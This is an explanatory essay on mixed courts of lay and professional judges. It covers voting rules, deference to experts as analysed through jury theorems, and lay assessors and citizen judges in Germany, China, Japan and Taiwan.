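The briefing in chambers can also influence lay members. Machura remarks that it matters whether the presiding judge looks out of the window and mumbles, or tells them to expect a pitiable defendant or a cunning criminal. In the administrative courts the professional judges first meet without the lay judges and explain the case to them on the day of the hearing, so the lay judges join a discussion that has already begun. A longer briefing partly makes up for this, because the lay judges can then suggest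 questions for the professionals to ask at the hearing.

Deals with the parties can leave lay judges with even less to decide. In a deal, the defendant typically confesses and the court promises a sentence within an agreed range. The presiding judge must tell the lay judges about any deal and explain it in the light of the evidence, and they may reject it. But a lay judge who learns of the deal that morning would have to undo what the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer have already settled, in a case the lay judge knows nothing about. Critics cited by Machura say the professionals push lay judges into accepting these deals.

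Iberl and Kinzig (2023), in *Die Rolle der Schöffen bei Absprachen im Strafprozess*, asked almost 9,000 German lay judges how many deals in criminal trials they had actively taken part in, and how many had gone ahead without them although they were in the building. They discuss the answers under the heading of lay judges' "(missing) participation". The higher courts may have unintentionally improved lay judges' position. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice began systematically overturning judgments based on deals, and Machura expected lay judges to gain if courts decided more during the trial itself.

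### Should lay judges read the file?

German courts have long kept the case file from lay judges in criminal cases, although they share it in commercial, labour, tax, social and administrative ones. The law requires a criminal court to base its judgment only on what it hears at the trial. Judges have argued that untrained people, unlike professionals, would confuse the police's account with the witnesses' testimony.

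Most legal scholars now find this patronising, as Rönnau acknowledges, and professionals may not be immune either. Experiments by the criminal lawyer Bernd Schünemann suggested that professional judges tend to follow the prosecutor's opinion. Rönnau uses the same research to argue against giving lay judges the file. If the file biases even professionals, giving it to lay judges would spread the bias and destroy the main advantage of having them, which is that somebody on the bench judges the case from the trial alone.

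Both sides have a point, because reading the file would make lay judges better at arguing with the professional judge but also more likely to agree. But Rönnau's fresh pair of eyes helps the defendant only if the lay judge's impression influences the deliberation, and a presiding judge can easily counter it with a detail from the file. As a compromise, the courts let lay judges see the written accusation and the main facts behind it once the prosecutor has read out the charge, but not the assessment of the evidence. The German Association of Lay Judges asks only for key parts of the file that are unlikely to prejudice anyone.

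### Questions in the courtroom

Lay judges have a right to question witnesses, but the presiding judge may reject questions as unsuitable and normally examines young witnesses alone. Some presiding judges reasonably want to hear a lay judge's question before anyone else does, because a careless question can expose the lay judge as biased and end the trial. Rönnau's example is "Can you tell us why you punched the old lady?" Machura cites an account of other presiding judges who took an additional question as an insult, because it implied that they had overlooked something.

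Training does little to encourage lay judges. The introductory sessions are short, and some of the judges who run them dwell on the behaviour that would disqualify a lay judge. "We hear little about our rights," one lay judge wrote. The warnings seem unnecessary, because observers have found that lay judges do not show their feelings in court.

### What helped lay judges prevail

Machura's survey of 301 administrative lay judges offers some evidence on which of these things matter. In a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, lay judges more often got a view accepted against a professional judge's if they felt accepted, had room to speak, had looked at the file before or during the hearing, or voiced a different opinion more often. Those at Dessau and Halle, two of the three courts in Saxony-Anhalt, prevailed less often than others. Education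 and years of service made no difference.

The result for years of service is the most surprising, because defenders of mixed courts often say that lay judges, unlike jurors, gain experience. Experience may still make them better judges, but it doesn't seem to help them win arguments. Two of the things that did help, room to speak and acceptance, depend largely on the professionals.

Some other findings are weaker than they look. People who object more often will win more often even if their chance of winning each argument stays the same. Keen lay judges may both read the file and argue well. Machura also concludes that strongly divergent views had less success, and bases this on the greater influence reported by lay judges who said the court's decisions matched their expectations. But a lay judge who has won an argument will naturally find the decision closer to what they expected.

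Machura (2007), in *Lay Assessors of German Administrative Courts*, found that lay judges disagreed with the professionals more often when their sense of justice was at issue. The earlier survey in Bochum and Frankfurt found no such effect. Women took part in deliberations less often than men, and the number of women on the bench did not explain the difference.

### Who speaks first and who votes first

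In a formal vote, German lay judges vote before the presiding judge, in order of age. Austrian lay judges also vote before the presiding judge, but in alphabetical order, according to the statute on JUSLINE, a legal database. These rules are meant to keep members from copying the vote of someone with more authority.

The voting order protects lay judges less than it seems to. Rönnau explains that when a court has only one professional judge, that judge makes a proposal, the lay judges vote, and the professional votes last. On larger benches, a professional who has prepared the case as reporting judge also votes before the lay judges. Lay judges therefore vote before the presiding judge, but they have usually heard a professional's opinion by then. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiments, people conformed much less when they first wrote down their own answers. A rule modelled on this would have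 lay judges give their views before the proposal. In Austria, the chair also controls the wording of what members vote on, according to *Regional Court as a jury and lay judge court* by the law firm Harlander & Partner.

The order of voting matters only in the few cases that German courts put to a formal vote. In the others, the presiding judge normally decides when the panel has reached agreement. A lay judge who wants a vote may have to ask for one, which takes some courage in a court that values consensus.

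Lay judges also depend on the presiding judge to explain the voting rules. Machura counts misrepresenting those rules as a major offence. On a bench of three professionals and two lay judges, for example, lay judges who wrongly believed that three votes were enough to convict would give up a veto without knowing they had it.

### What the votes can do

In Germany, section 263 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires two-thirds of the votes for any decision against a defendant on guilt or punishment (English text in the University of Nottingham's *Presumption of innocence*). The *Merkblatt für Schöffen*, the state justice administrations' leaflet for lay judges, gives this as two votes out of three, three out of four or four out of five. German administrative courts need only a simple majority. Sweden requires three of four votes to convict. Japan requires five of nine, and Taiwan, where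 citizen judges also serve for a single trial, requires six of nine. In both countries, at least one professional judge must vote to convict. Córdoba decides by simple majority.

The table shows how many lay votes are enough to acquit or to convict if every professional disagrees. For the administrative court, the two columns cover rulings for and against the citizen.

| Court | Professionals + lay members | Lay votes enough to acquit | Lay votes enough to convict | Lay votes the professionals need to convict |
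|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, lower criminal court | 1 + 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Germany, lower criminal court with a second professional | 2 + 2 | 2 | Never enough | 1 |
| Germany, regional criminal court | 3 + 2 | 2 | Never enough | 1 |
| Germany, administrative court | 3 + 2 | Never enough | Never enough | 0 |
| Austria, court with one professional | 1 + 2 | 2 | Never enough | 1 |
| Sweden, district court | 1 + 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
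| Japan | 3 + 6 | 5 | Never enough | 2 |
| Taiwan | 3 + 6 | 4 | Never enough | 3 |
| Córdoba | 3 + 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Most of these courts let lay members block a conviction that the professionals want, but fewer let them convict a defendant whom the professionals would acquit. In Austria's court with one professional, two lay judges outnumber the chair, as they do in Germany, but Harlander & Partner note that they cannot convict against the chair's vote. The German administrative court is the only one in the table where the professionals can decide every question without a lay vote, although it has the same numbers of professionals and lay judges as the regional criminal court, three and two.

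The rules on sentencing give lay judges more power than the table suggests. If members propose different sentences and none has enough votes, the court adds the votes for the harshest sentence to those for the next harshest, and so on, until it reaches the required majority. In the leaflet's example, two members of a bench of five want a year in prison, two want eight months and one wants six months. The sentence is eight months, because four votes count towards it. If three members want six months and two want four, the sentence is four months, because three votes are not enough for six. Two lay judges who agree on a milder sentence can therefore impose it even if all three professionals want a harsher one.

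On the three-member court, the rule always selects the middle proposal. Suppose the professional wants 24 months. If one lay judge wants 12 and the other 30, the sentence is 24 months, and the professional has prevailed without persuading anybody. If the lay judges want 12 and 20, the sentence is 20 months. So the lay judges can change the sentence only if both want a shorter one than the professional does, or both want a longer one.

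Prosecutors are said to ask for a second professional judge on the lower criminal court when they fear the lay judges' influence, but the arithmetic also casts doubt on what they gain. Two lay judges who want an acquittal get one whether they sit with one professional or two, and a lone lay judge is outvoted either way if the professionals agree. The second professional can change votes on procedure, where a simple majority is enough and the presiding judge's vote breaks a tie. Beyond that, prosecutors who make this request must be counting on another professional voice in the discussion.

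### Outnumbering the professionals, and agreeing with each other

Machura considers it proven that lay judges have more influence when they outnumber the professionals, and the most when they have a clear majority. When they are in the minority, professionals who have worked together for years can decide the case among themselves and reduce the lay judges' role to a formality. That would explain why the lay judges on Germany's regional criminal courts may have little influence in practice despite their veto.

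The evidence comes mainly from Casper and Zeisel's survey of presiding judges and from Rennig's 1993 study. It fits Machura's own surveys, in which lay judges on the lower criminal courts were more likely than those on the administrative courts to think that lay members had changed some results. But benches with three professionals also hear the most serious or most technical cases, in which lay judges might have less influence regardless of how many professionals sit with them.

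German lawmakers have twice reduced the number of lay members. Until 1924, twelve jurors decided guilt in the most serious cases without any professional judges. A reform that year replaced them with a bench of three professional judges and six lay members, and in 1975 lawmakers cut the six to two. Under today's two-thirds rule, the six lay members of the 1924 court could have convicted on their own, but the two who now sit on a bench of five can only block a conviction.

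Even when lay members are in the majority, their numbers help only if they vote together. Rennig's anecdotal evidence suggests that a professional who stands alone against both lay judges has a good chance of winning one of them over, whereas a lay judge who stands alone is more likely to give way than to convince anybody. Each needs one more vote, so the difference must come from status, knowledge or control of the discussion.

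If Rennig is right, lay judges would benefit from comparing their views before the presiding judge gives an opinion. German courts make this difficult. Machura reports that lay judges in Bochum and Frankfurt complained of having no room of their own and having to wait in the corridor in public view, and that their welcome in chambers was often very brief. Germany could copy Córdoba, where lay members are supposed to deliberate among themselves first. This would take a few minutes per case and need no change to the voting rules. It would also give the two lay judges more chance to influence each other, as Swedish lay judges do.

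### Who writes the reasons

After the vote, the professional judge writes the judgment, which German lay judges neither draft nor sign. This usually hardly matters, because everyone agreed. But a professional judge outvoted by the lay judges must justify a decision he or she thinks is wrong.

Rennig notes that an outvoted professional cannot set the decision aside, even if the lay judges have convicted someone who is plainly innocent. But the professional can write reasons that help an appeal to succeed, whether against a conviction, an acquittal or a lenient sentence. Machura lists blunter methods. Some outvoted judges have let the interested party know that they disagreed, even in open court, and some have reportedly put obvious mistakes into the written judgment so that the appeal court had to overturn it.

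Nobody knows how often outvoted professional judges deliberately write weak judgments. Rennig called for research into how many do so and why, but the duty to keep the vote secret hinders such research, and Rönnau notes that breaching it is a crime. A lay judge who reads the judgment and recognises sabotage therefore cannot publicly explain what happened. A weak judgment also does not prove bad faith, since a conscientious judge who sees no good argument for an acquittal may do their best and still defend it unconvincingly.

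The effect also depends on the kind of appeal. An appeal on fact and law from the lower criminal court leads to a new hearing, where another bench can reach the same result for better reasons. A review limited to points of law relies on the written judgment, so flawed reasons can get it overturned.

When a professional argues in the deliberation that a judgment will not survive an appeal, the argument is stronger because the same professional will write the reasons that the appeal court reads. Lay judges who suspect this have a practical reason to give way, even if they are sure that they are right and do not defer to the professional's opinion at all.

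Reformers have proposed that lay judges routinely sign the final text of the judgment, or that the court write down its main reasoning right after deliberating for everyone to sign. In the 1950s, East German courts already had to write their reasons in the deliberation room after the vote, and every judge, lay or professional, signed them. Signing would help lay judges catch a judgment that misreports the evidence or leaves out the argument that persuaded them. It would help less with legal flaws, which most lay judges would not notice.

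## When is deferring to the experts the right thing to do?

A lay judge who votes with the professional only because objecting is unpleasant may still vote for the right verdict. Most people sensibly accept their doctor's reading of an X-ray. Whether a panel member should defer to the experts in the same way depends on the kind of question. A factual question, such as whether the accused broke into the house, has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the members should vote in whatever way is most likely to get it right.

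### How much should each vote count?

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem in 1785. If all members of a group are equally accurate, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they reach their views independently, then a majority vote is more likely to be right than any one member. The majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives the example of thirteen people who are each right 80 per cent of the time and whose majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

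The members of a mixed panel are not equally accurate, at least on questions that call for training. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), looked for the best way to combine the votes of people with unequal ability. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, proved that each independent vote should count in proportion to ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right and ln is the natural logarithm. A voter who is right half the time therefore gets no weight.

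The formula works because p/(1−p) is the odds that the voter is right. A professional judge who is right 80 per cent of the time gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of their verdict. A lay judge who is right 65 per cent of the time gives odds of about 1.86 to 1. Independent odds multiply, so two such lay judges together give about 3.4 to 1, and the court should still follow the professional. If each lay judge is right 70 per cent of the time, they give 5.4 to 1, and the court should follow them. The lay judges should prevail if each is right more than two-thirds of the time. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the professional's vote weighs 1.39, and each lay judge's weighs 0.62 in the first case and 0.85 in the second.

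Courts don't weight votes, so the table also shows how often a simple majority is right. The professional is right 80 per cent of the time in every row, and the lay judges decide independently.

| Each lay judge is right | Combined weight of the two (professional: 1.39) | Should they override the professional? | Simple majority is right | A unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.81 | No | 74.4% | 90.0% |
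| 65% | 1.24 | No | 78.7% | 93.2% |
| 70% | 1.69 | Yes | 82.6% | 95.6% |
| 75% | 2.20 | Yes | 86.3% | 97.3% |

If the lay judges were right 65 per cent of the time, the court would do slightly better if the professional decided alone, but at 70 per cent it would do better with their votes. These figures are invented, because nobody knows how often real professional or lay judges are right about guilt. Studies comparing judges with juries show how often they agree, but not which of them is correct.

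### Whom to compare with the professional

A lay judge who is right 70 per cent of the time should defer to a professional who is right 80 per cent of the time if only the two of them are deciding, but not if a second, equally accurate lay judge sits with them. On that three-member court, a lay judge's disagreement with the professional affects the verdict only if the other lay judge also disagrees. When both disagree with the professional, and all three have judged independently, the lay judges are right 58 per cent of the time. A lay judge should therefore compare the professional's accuracy with that of both lay judges together.

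Experiments suggest that people find this hard to see. In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), groups guessed which of two boxes held a prize. In groups of five, one expert received a hint that was right 70 per cent of the time, while the others' hints were right between 50 and 70 per cent of the time. Members knew how reliable their own hint was and could hand their vote to the expert. The researchers calculated that members should do so only if their hint was right less than about 54 per cent of the time, which would be true of roughly one in five members. The group would then be right 73.1 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent if everyone voted and 70 per cent if everyone deferred to the expert.

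Members of the experiment's groups of five and fifteen delegated their votes between two and three and a half times as often as they should have. The effect on the groups' results was too small to measure reliably. But the researchers also used the data to simulate many more votes, and when delegation and voting by everyone gave different answers, voting by everyone was right more than two-thirds of the time. Members who could abstain instead of delegating abstained about as often as they should have.

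*Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) found a larger loss. Each group member received a private hint that was right 65 per cent of the time, and the whole group saw a shared hint that was right 70 per cent of the time. Groups of fifteen followed the shared hint in every decision, so they were right 70.0 per cent of the time, compared with 82.8 per cent for groups of fifteen without it. The shared hint made no clear difference in groups of seven.

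Afterwards, the researchers asked some participants whether they would rather follow the shared hint alone or a majority of the fifteen private hints. The majority would have been right about 89 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent of those who had seen the better shared hint preferred to follow it alone. So people defer partly because they underestimate what a group of moderately accurate people can achieve, not only because they feel inferior or uncomfortable. But the members of these groups could not talk to each other. A real lay judge can hear the professional's reasons, and a good reason may improve the lay judge's own view instead of replacing it.

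### What copying costs

If both lay judges copy the professional, the court is right 80 per cent of the time, however accurate the lay judges would have been alone. On a three-member court, one copier has the same effect, because the professional then always has two votes. Large panels can lose more accuracy. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group whose members are each right 60 per cent of the time when they think for themselves, but copy one particular member a fifth of the time. When that member is wrong, only 48 per cent of the others can be expected to vote correctly (60 per cent of the four-fifths who think for themselves), so the majority is wrong too. The group is therefore right only 60 per cent of the time, although with independent voting it would almost always be right.

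Copying also makes unanimity misleading. When lay judges who are right 65 per cent of the time independently agree with the professional, the verdict is right 93 per cent of the time. If they simply copy the professional, it is right only 80 per cent of the time.

This matters most in criminal trials, where convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Suppose a court should convict only if it is at least 90 per cent sure, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset. If the lay judges vote independently and are each right 65 per cent of the time, a unanimous vote for guilt meets that standard. If one lay judge sides with the professional and the other objects, the lay votes cancel out and the probability of guilt is only 80 per cent, so the court should acquit. But if both lay judges always copy the professional, every vote is unanimous and the court will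 convict people who are only 80 per cent likely to be guilty. So even lay judges who are not accurate enough to override the professional can protect defendants by saying when they disagree. Prosecutors drop weak cases, so real defendants are more likely to be guilty at the outset than this example assumes, which would raise all these probabilities.

Philosophers disagree about whether a copied opinion is always worthless as evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that followers who would believe their leader whether or not the leader was right add nothing to the leader's own opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that this is not always true. It plausibly fails, for example, when followers choose their leader carefully, since their choice is then some evidence that the leader is reliable. This exception would rarely apply in a mixed court, because lay judges don't choose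 who presides, but it would apply to a lay judge who has learned over several years which professionals to trust and follows only those.

Lay judges who never copy anyone are not fully independent either, because everyone on the bench hears the same witnesses. If the neighbour lies convincingly about seeing the burglar, all three judges may reach the wrong verdict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, even a huge group cannot do better than the evidence its members share. So the gain from independent lay votes is probably smaller than the table suggests. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), independence is perhaps the hardest of the theorem's assumptions to relax.

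### How can a lay member tell?

The weighting rule is useful only to people who know roughly how accurate each member is. Grofman and colleagues describe a way to estimate this without knowing the right answers, by counting how often each member agrees with the majority. This method would fail badly on a panel whose lay members defer to the professional, because the professional would always be in the majority and would look infallible.

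Goldman suggests that people without expertise can look at an expert's arguments, credentials, track record and possible biases, and at what other experts think. Most of this is hard to get in a deliberation room, because the presiding judge is often the only expert there and lay judges seldom learn whether past verdicts were correct. Lay judges can still ask for arguments and notice whether the answers address their doubts.

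Whether to defer depends on an expert's impartiality as well as competence. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what people should do when experts may be biased or have interests that differ from their own. A presiding judge who wants to finish the day's cases may know the law well and still have a reason to call a doubtful case clear.

The right amount of deference can also vary within a single case. A foreman on a labour court may be right 85 per cent of the time about whether workers normally ignore a safety rule, but little better than chance about what the statute requires. He should stick to his own judgment on the first question and defer on the second. German labour judges describe doing roughly this.

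### Questions of value

The weighting rule assumes that all members want the same thing. Nitzan and Paroush's 1982 article concerns people with "identical objectives", and in *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* a correct choice is the one that best serves the norms the experts share. Suppose the burglar has confessed and the court must choose between probation and a year in prison. One judge may care most about deterring burglars, and another about giving a young man a second chance. They can agree on every fact and still disagree about the sentence, and there is no obvious p to put into the formula.

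Some dispute that value questions lack correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the jury theorem needs only a standard of correctness that exists before the panel decides, and a society's shared moral rules could supply one. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating the majority choice of an infinitely large public as correct. By that standard, lay members may be more expert than professional judges. If 65 per cent of the public would prefer probation, a random citizen has a 65 per cent chance of agreeing with the majority. A professional judge whose income, schooling and colleagues are unlike most people's might have only a 50 per cent chance, in which case the judge's vote would get zero weight.

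This argument is weaker for real lay judges, who are older and better educated than the public. Majority opinion is also a bad standard where the majority is prejudiced. But the argument still shows that a professional who is more accurate about facts is not necessarily more accurate about what the public values.

### Values presented as facts

Many of the questions that panels decide mix fact and value. A psychiatrist who tells a court that an offender is dangerous has made two judgments. One is factual, for example that he has a 20 per cent chance of committing another violent offence within five years. The other is that a 20 per cent risk is too high to justify releasing him. The psychiatrist knows far more than the lay judges about the first, but has no special authority on the second. If the lay judges accept that the offender is dangerous, they leave both judgments to the psychiatrist,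 perhaps without noticing. The same can happen when a committee accepts an engineer's assurance that a bridge, a drug plant or an AI system is "safe".

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid such value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do.

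Jeffrey's reply suggests a useful rule for mixed panels, in which the expert gives the probability and all members then decide whether the risk is acceptable. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because experts also make choices when they estimate the probability. Heather Douglas showed this in 2000 with studies of the chemical dioxin, in which pathologists disagreed about whether the same slides of rat liver showed cancer. An expert who counts borderline slides as cancer will report a higher risk than one who doesn't. Lay members are unlikely to notice such a choice unless they ask how the expert classified doubtful cases and how much classifying them differently would change the probability.

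### Does training improve value judgments too?

Some people would defer to professionals even on questions of value. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of burglars knows what prison did to some of them, and can treat like cases alike, which is part of fairness. A doctor who has seen patients live with a side effect may have a better idea of how bad it is than someone who has only read its name. Legal training also teaches people to ignore irrelevant facts, which a lay judge who is harsher on defendants with Arabic names needs to learn. The philosopher Peter Singer argued more generally in 1972 that people who are practised in moral argument, understand its concepts and have time to think about it are more likely to reach sound moral conclusions.

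These are good reasons to listen to professionals, but most of them concern facts that bear on a value judgment, and lay members can weigh those facts too once they have heard them. If legal training reliably led to the right answer on open questions, professional judges with the same training should mostly agree, but they differed widely in the Swedish asylum appeals.

Even if experts had better moral judgment, that would not settle who should decide. The political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may judge political questions better than others, but denies that this entitles them to rule, partly because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. His argument is about whole societies, and it is weaker for a panel whose professional has passed exams and answers to a higher court. But those exams test law or medicine, and passing them is little evidence that someone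 is good at deciding how much risk other people should bear.

The hardest case for a lay member is when a professional strongly feels that a sentence is too harsh but cannot explain why. Long experience can produce sound judgments that are hard to put into words, but habit and prejudice can produce convictions that are equally hard to explain. A lay member has some reason to give the professional's hunch weight if they have seen earlier ones turn out well, but very little if the two met that morning.

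## When do lay members mainly lend legitimacy?

A government may seat lay people on a court for reasons unrelated to how well they judge. The Soviet Union's ordinary trial courts put two lay people, called people's assessors, beside a professional judge and gave each assessor a full vote. According to Xin He's *Double Whammy*, the early Soviet regime used these courts to demonstrate that workers held state power, and wanted the assessors to keep watch on judges from the old middle class. People later called the assessors "nodders" because they depended entirely on the judge, who depended on instructions from party and local officials. An assessor who persuaded the judge to acquit would have achieved little if a party official had already asked for a conviction.

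Machura concluded in 2003 that Russia's lay assessors hardly worked as an independent counterweight. Russia had meanwhile brought back juries, which met more resistance. The authorities adjusted charges to keep cases away from juries, judges kept relevant evidence from jurors, and appeal courts readily overturned jury verdicts. Hans and colleagues add that Russia has taken political trials away from juries, officially because of anti-government bias and the intimidation of jurors. Nobody seems to have made a similar effort to restrict the lay assessors, which suggests that they rarely obstructed the authorities.

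### Assessors in a Chinese court

China also has people's assessors with the same formal rights as judges. Wang and Fukurai (2015), in *China's Lay Participation in the Justice System*, report that some courts stopped using them in the 1980s and 1990s, while others called on the same pensioners and unemployed people so often that they became full-time staff. Critics said they sat through trials like puppets. A 2004 law therefore required courts to pick assessors at random for each case, and to train and compensate them.

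Xin He spent a month in 2012 at a district court in Shaanxi, a province in western China, to see how lay assessors behaved in trials and deliberations. Few deliberations took place, so Xin He interviewed eight judges, the official who ran the assessor scheme and the eleven assessors who came to the court that month. Xin He also interviewed judges in eleven other provinces and cities by telephone to find out how typical the court was.

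Assessors sat in 713 of the 775 cases that the court heard under its normal procedure in 2011. That procedure requires a bench of three, and the court was short of judges, so each assessor freed a judge for other work. A judge could hear a simpler case alone, but only if it finished within three months, and many overran as caseloads rose. The law required the court to pick assessors at random, but it did not. One assessor sat in 139 cases that year and another in four, because the administrator called people who were always available and got on with the judges.

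Assessors usually took part in the decision only by signing the minutes of a deliberation that had never happened. A clerk wrote the minutes, most often recording the assessor's contribution as "agreed". Some assessors signed after the court had announced its judgment. A judge in another province said the court there used to keep a personal seal for each assessor, which made signing more convenient.

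The assessors had several reasons to stay quiet. They had not seen the file, and some admitted they barely understood the issues. They earned 35 yuan per case, a little over half the average daily income in the city, and those who caused trouble could expect to be called less often. One assessor who suspected corruption had not reported it, explaining, "I still want to keep this appointment for a few more years!" Others saw no risk in signing, because senior officials had approved the decision. The judges could be punished for a wrong decision, and saw no reason to share power with assessors, who could not be punished.

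Many of these assessors therefore signed because they depended on the court, not because they had adopted the judge's view. Some had a view of their own, and others had never heard the judge's. More training or expertise would not end this kind of silence.

Almost every judge and assessor said that no assessor had ever challenged a judge. Xin He found three exceptions. In a dispute over a subsidised flat, two assessors, one of them a friend of the defendant, complained to a senior official, who ordered a deliberation, and they outvoted the judge. The judge's view still went into the judgment, and the assessors found out from the parties. In a 1991 case about coal, an assessor disagreed with the head of the tribunal, whose opinion prevailed. In the third, an assessor noticed that the minutes contained an opinion he had never expressed, but signed them to spare a young judge embarrassment.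 A count of outvotings would include the first case as lay influence, although the vote did not change the result.

The assessors did influence some cases in other ways. One who had sat in more than 250 cases remembered two in which a judge had taken his advice. In one of them, a taxi driver who had run over a beggar, and who had a baby, received a suspended sentence. Older assessors were good at persuading families to settle, sometimes better than the judges.

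A court in Guangdong province used assessors more deliberately. Its president told Xin He that the court gave cases with difficult litigants to benches of four assessors and one judge, because such people distrusted judges and might protest. One such bench set the compensation for a man who had fallen into a coma during hospital treatment. The court used these benches in fewer than ten of its more than 10,000 cases a year. The assessors both lent legitimacy and had influence, because the court gave them real votes in cases where it needed the loser to accept the result.

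One court in a poor region is weak evidence about a whole country. Assessors took part in deliberations more often in some richer provinces, which could afford to pay them to come back. But a court in Hainan invited only one assessor per bench to keep the judges in the majority, and judges in Sichuan stepped in when the first assessor disagreed, to influence the second. The account from the main court is also more reliable than most interview evidence on mixed courts, because assessors and judges agreed on it even though it made neither group look good.

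Xin He argues that judges everywhere know more law than lay members and control the procedure, but that China is extreme because in an authoritarian state the government also controls the judges, who protect themselves by controlling the assessors.

### What China changed in 2018

The People's Assessors Law of 2018 addresses the gap in legal knowledge. In major cases, four assessors now sit with three judges and concentrate on the facts, so they outnumber the judges on the questions where legal training matters least. On three-member benches, assessors still help decide both facts and law. But the law does not change who approves a decision or who answers for a wrong one.

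The official figures cannot show whether the reform worked. Xinhua's *China's people's assessors top 340,000, up 62 pct since 2018* (2026) summarises a report by the Supreme People's Court, which says assessors have taken part in 15.5 million cases since the law took effect. More than half of the assessors are grassroots officials, farmers, community workers or people in flexible employment. Xinhua is a state news agency and the court was assessing its own scheme, but the larger problem is that these figures measure attendance, which was already 92 per cent at the Shaanxi court in 2011. It would be more useful to know how often assessors and judges in seven-member cases differed on the facts, and whose view the judgment then followed.

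### Japan

Public mistrust of judges helped bring about the new mixed courts in Japan, Taiwan and Córdoba. In Japan, criticism of judges followed several wrongful convictions in death penalty cases and a conviction rate of nearly 100 per cent. The rate has stayed at 98 per cent or more since the mixed courts opened in 2009.

If lay judges have had an effect visible in court records, it is in sentencing. Hans cites the criminologist Mari Hirayama, who observed that sentences for sexual assault seemed to become more severe under the new courts. Women are better represented among the lay judges than among the professionals, and on average they find victims of sexual assault more credible than men do. But Japan had also given victims the right to take part in trials and question witnesses about half a year before the new courts began, and that could also have made sentences more severe.

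The Japanese Supreme Court's review of the first three years of lay judge trials found harsher sentences for sexual offences and fatal assaults, but also more suspended sentences for arson and attempted murder. Victim participation does not easily explain the more lenient sentences. The mixed pattern looks more like a different view of which crimes deserve sympathy, which is the kind of contribution lay judges are supposed to make. The change is modest, perhaps because every bench looks at a chart of past sentences for similar crimes before it decides. The chart shows lay judges how professionals sentenced earlier cases before they have formed their own opinions.

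Professional judges hear the appeals without lay judges. In 2012 the Supreme Court restored a lay-judge court's acquittal in a drug-smuggling case, and held that an appeal court must show specifically why the trial court's findings were unreasonable before overturning them. The Supreme Court has deferred less to lay-judge courts on sentencing. A bench with lay judges gave two parents 15 years each for the death of their small daughter, although the prosecutors had asked for 10. In 2014 the Supreme Court reduced this to 10 years for the father and 8 for the mother, because the bench had given no convincing reason for departing so far from earlier sentences. The following year it let stand two appeal rulings that had replaced death sentences with life imprisonment.

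These rulings treat lay judges as real judges of fact and allow them some room on sentencing. They also imply that the trial benches were deciding differently than the professionals would have alone, since otherwise there would have been little to correct.

In the questionnaires that Japanese courts hand out after trials, more than nine in ten lay judges call serving a good experience. Some former lay judges have become active in public affairs for the first time. Roughly three-quarters of respondents say that the atmosphere made it easy to speak, but that doesn't mean they changed anyone's mind.

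### Taiwan

Taiwan's mixed courts began work in January 2023. *The judicial practice of citizen judge system* (International Association of Judges, 2023) lists among the system's aims better verdicts, mutual understanding between the public and the judiciary, and less disagreement between judges and lay people. The last aim could be met by judges learning from citizens or by citizens learning to see cases as judges do.

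The first official figures suggest that Taiwan's citizen judge courts run smoothly. According to an official of the Judicial Yuan, which runs Taiwan's courts, citizen judges had heard 636 cases by the end of 2025, and the appeal court had overturned only one because of an error in applying the law, without changing the sentence (邱, 2026, *國民法官制度精進座談會 各界籲擴大適用與完善保障*).

In *Criminal Adjudication and Global Citizenship*, Lee (2026) reports a different figure, based on 128 published judgments. Appeal courts had reversed 10 of these, sent 2 back for retrial and dismissed 78 appeals, so about one in nine decided appeals led to a reversal. Both accounts could be right if the official was counting only errors of law, because in several of Lee's cases the appeal court objected to the length of the sentence.

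Lee concludes that sensational media coverage leads citizen judges to push sentences up. If so, they do more than lend legitimacy, but the evidence is thin. Eighteen of the 51 intentional homicide cases ended in life imprisonment. Lee believes this is more than professional judges used to impose, but gives no earlier rate for comparison. At least four of the ten reversals shortened a long sentence, but appeal courts also shorten sentences imposed by professional judges, so this would be informative only alongside the same figure for courts without citizens.

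A murder case in 2026 showed a different risk, that lay members may be blamed for a decision they may not control. The New Taipei District Court gave a man life imprisonment for killing his wife and her sister in the street, although prosecutors had asked for the death penalty. When parliament passed the act in 2020, Taiwan News reported that a death sentence would need six of the nine votes, including at least one professional's. Since a Constitutional Court ruling in 2024, all three professionals must agree. According to the 聯合報 editorial *讓國民法官精神創傷的制度，不必修改嗎？*, people online nevertheless accused the citizen judges of indulging a murderer. Five of the six stayed away when the court read out its verdict. One of them later complained anonymously to the media that a single professional can block a death sentence even if all six citizens support it. Critics quoted in the editorial call citizen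 judges "legal human shields".

The victims' father has said that the panel voted eight to one for death, with only the presiding judge against (三立新聞網, *砍死姊妹花逃死！8比1判無期 老父痛哭：難道殺滿3人才算情節重大？*, 2026), but nobody outside the court can check this. The court explained its decision on legal grounds, saying that it could not establish a plan to kill both women or a high risk of reoffending, and so could not class the crime among the most serious (曹, *男殺妻子小姨子判無期 新北院：不符憲判8最嚴重要件無從判死*, 2026). Requiring the professionals to be unanimous before the state executes someone is also a reasonable safeguard, and it does not affect the citizens' votes on guilt.

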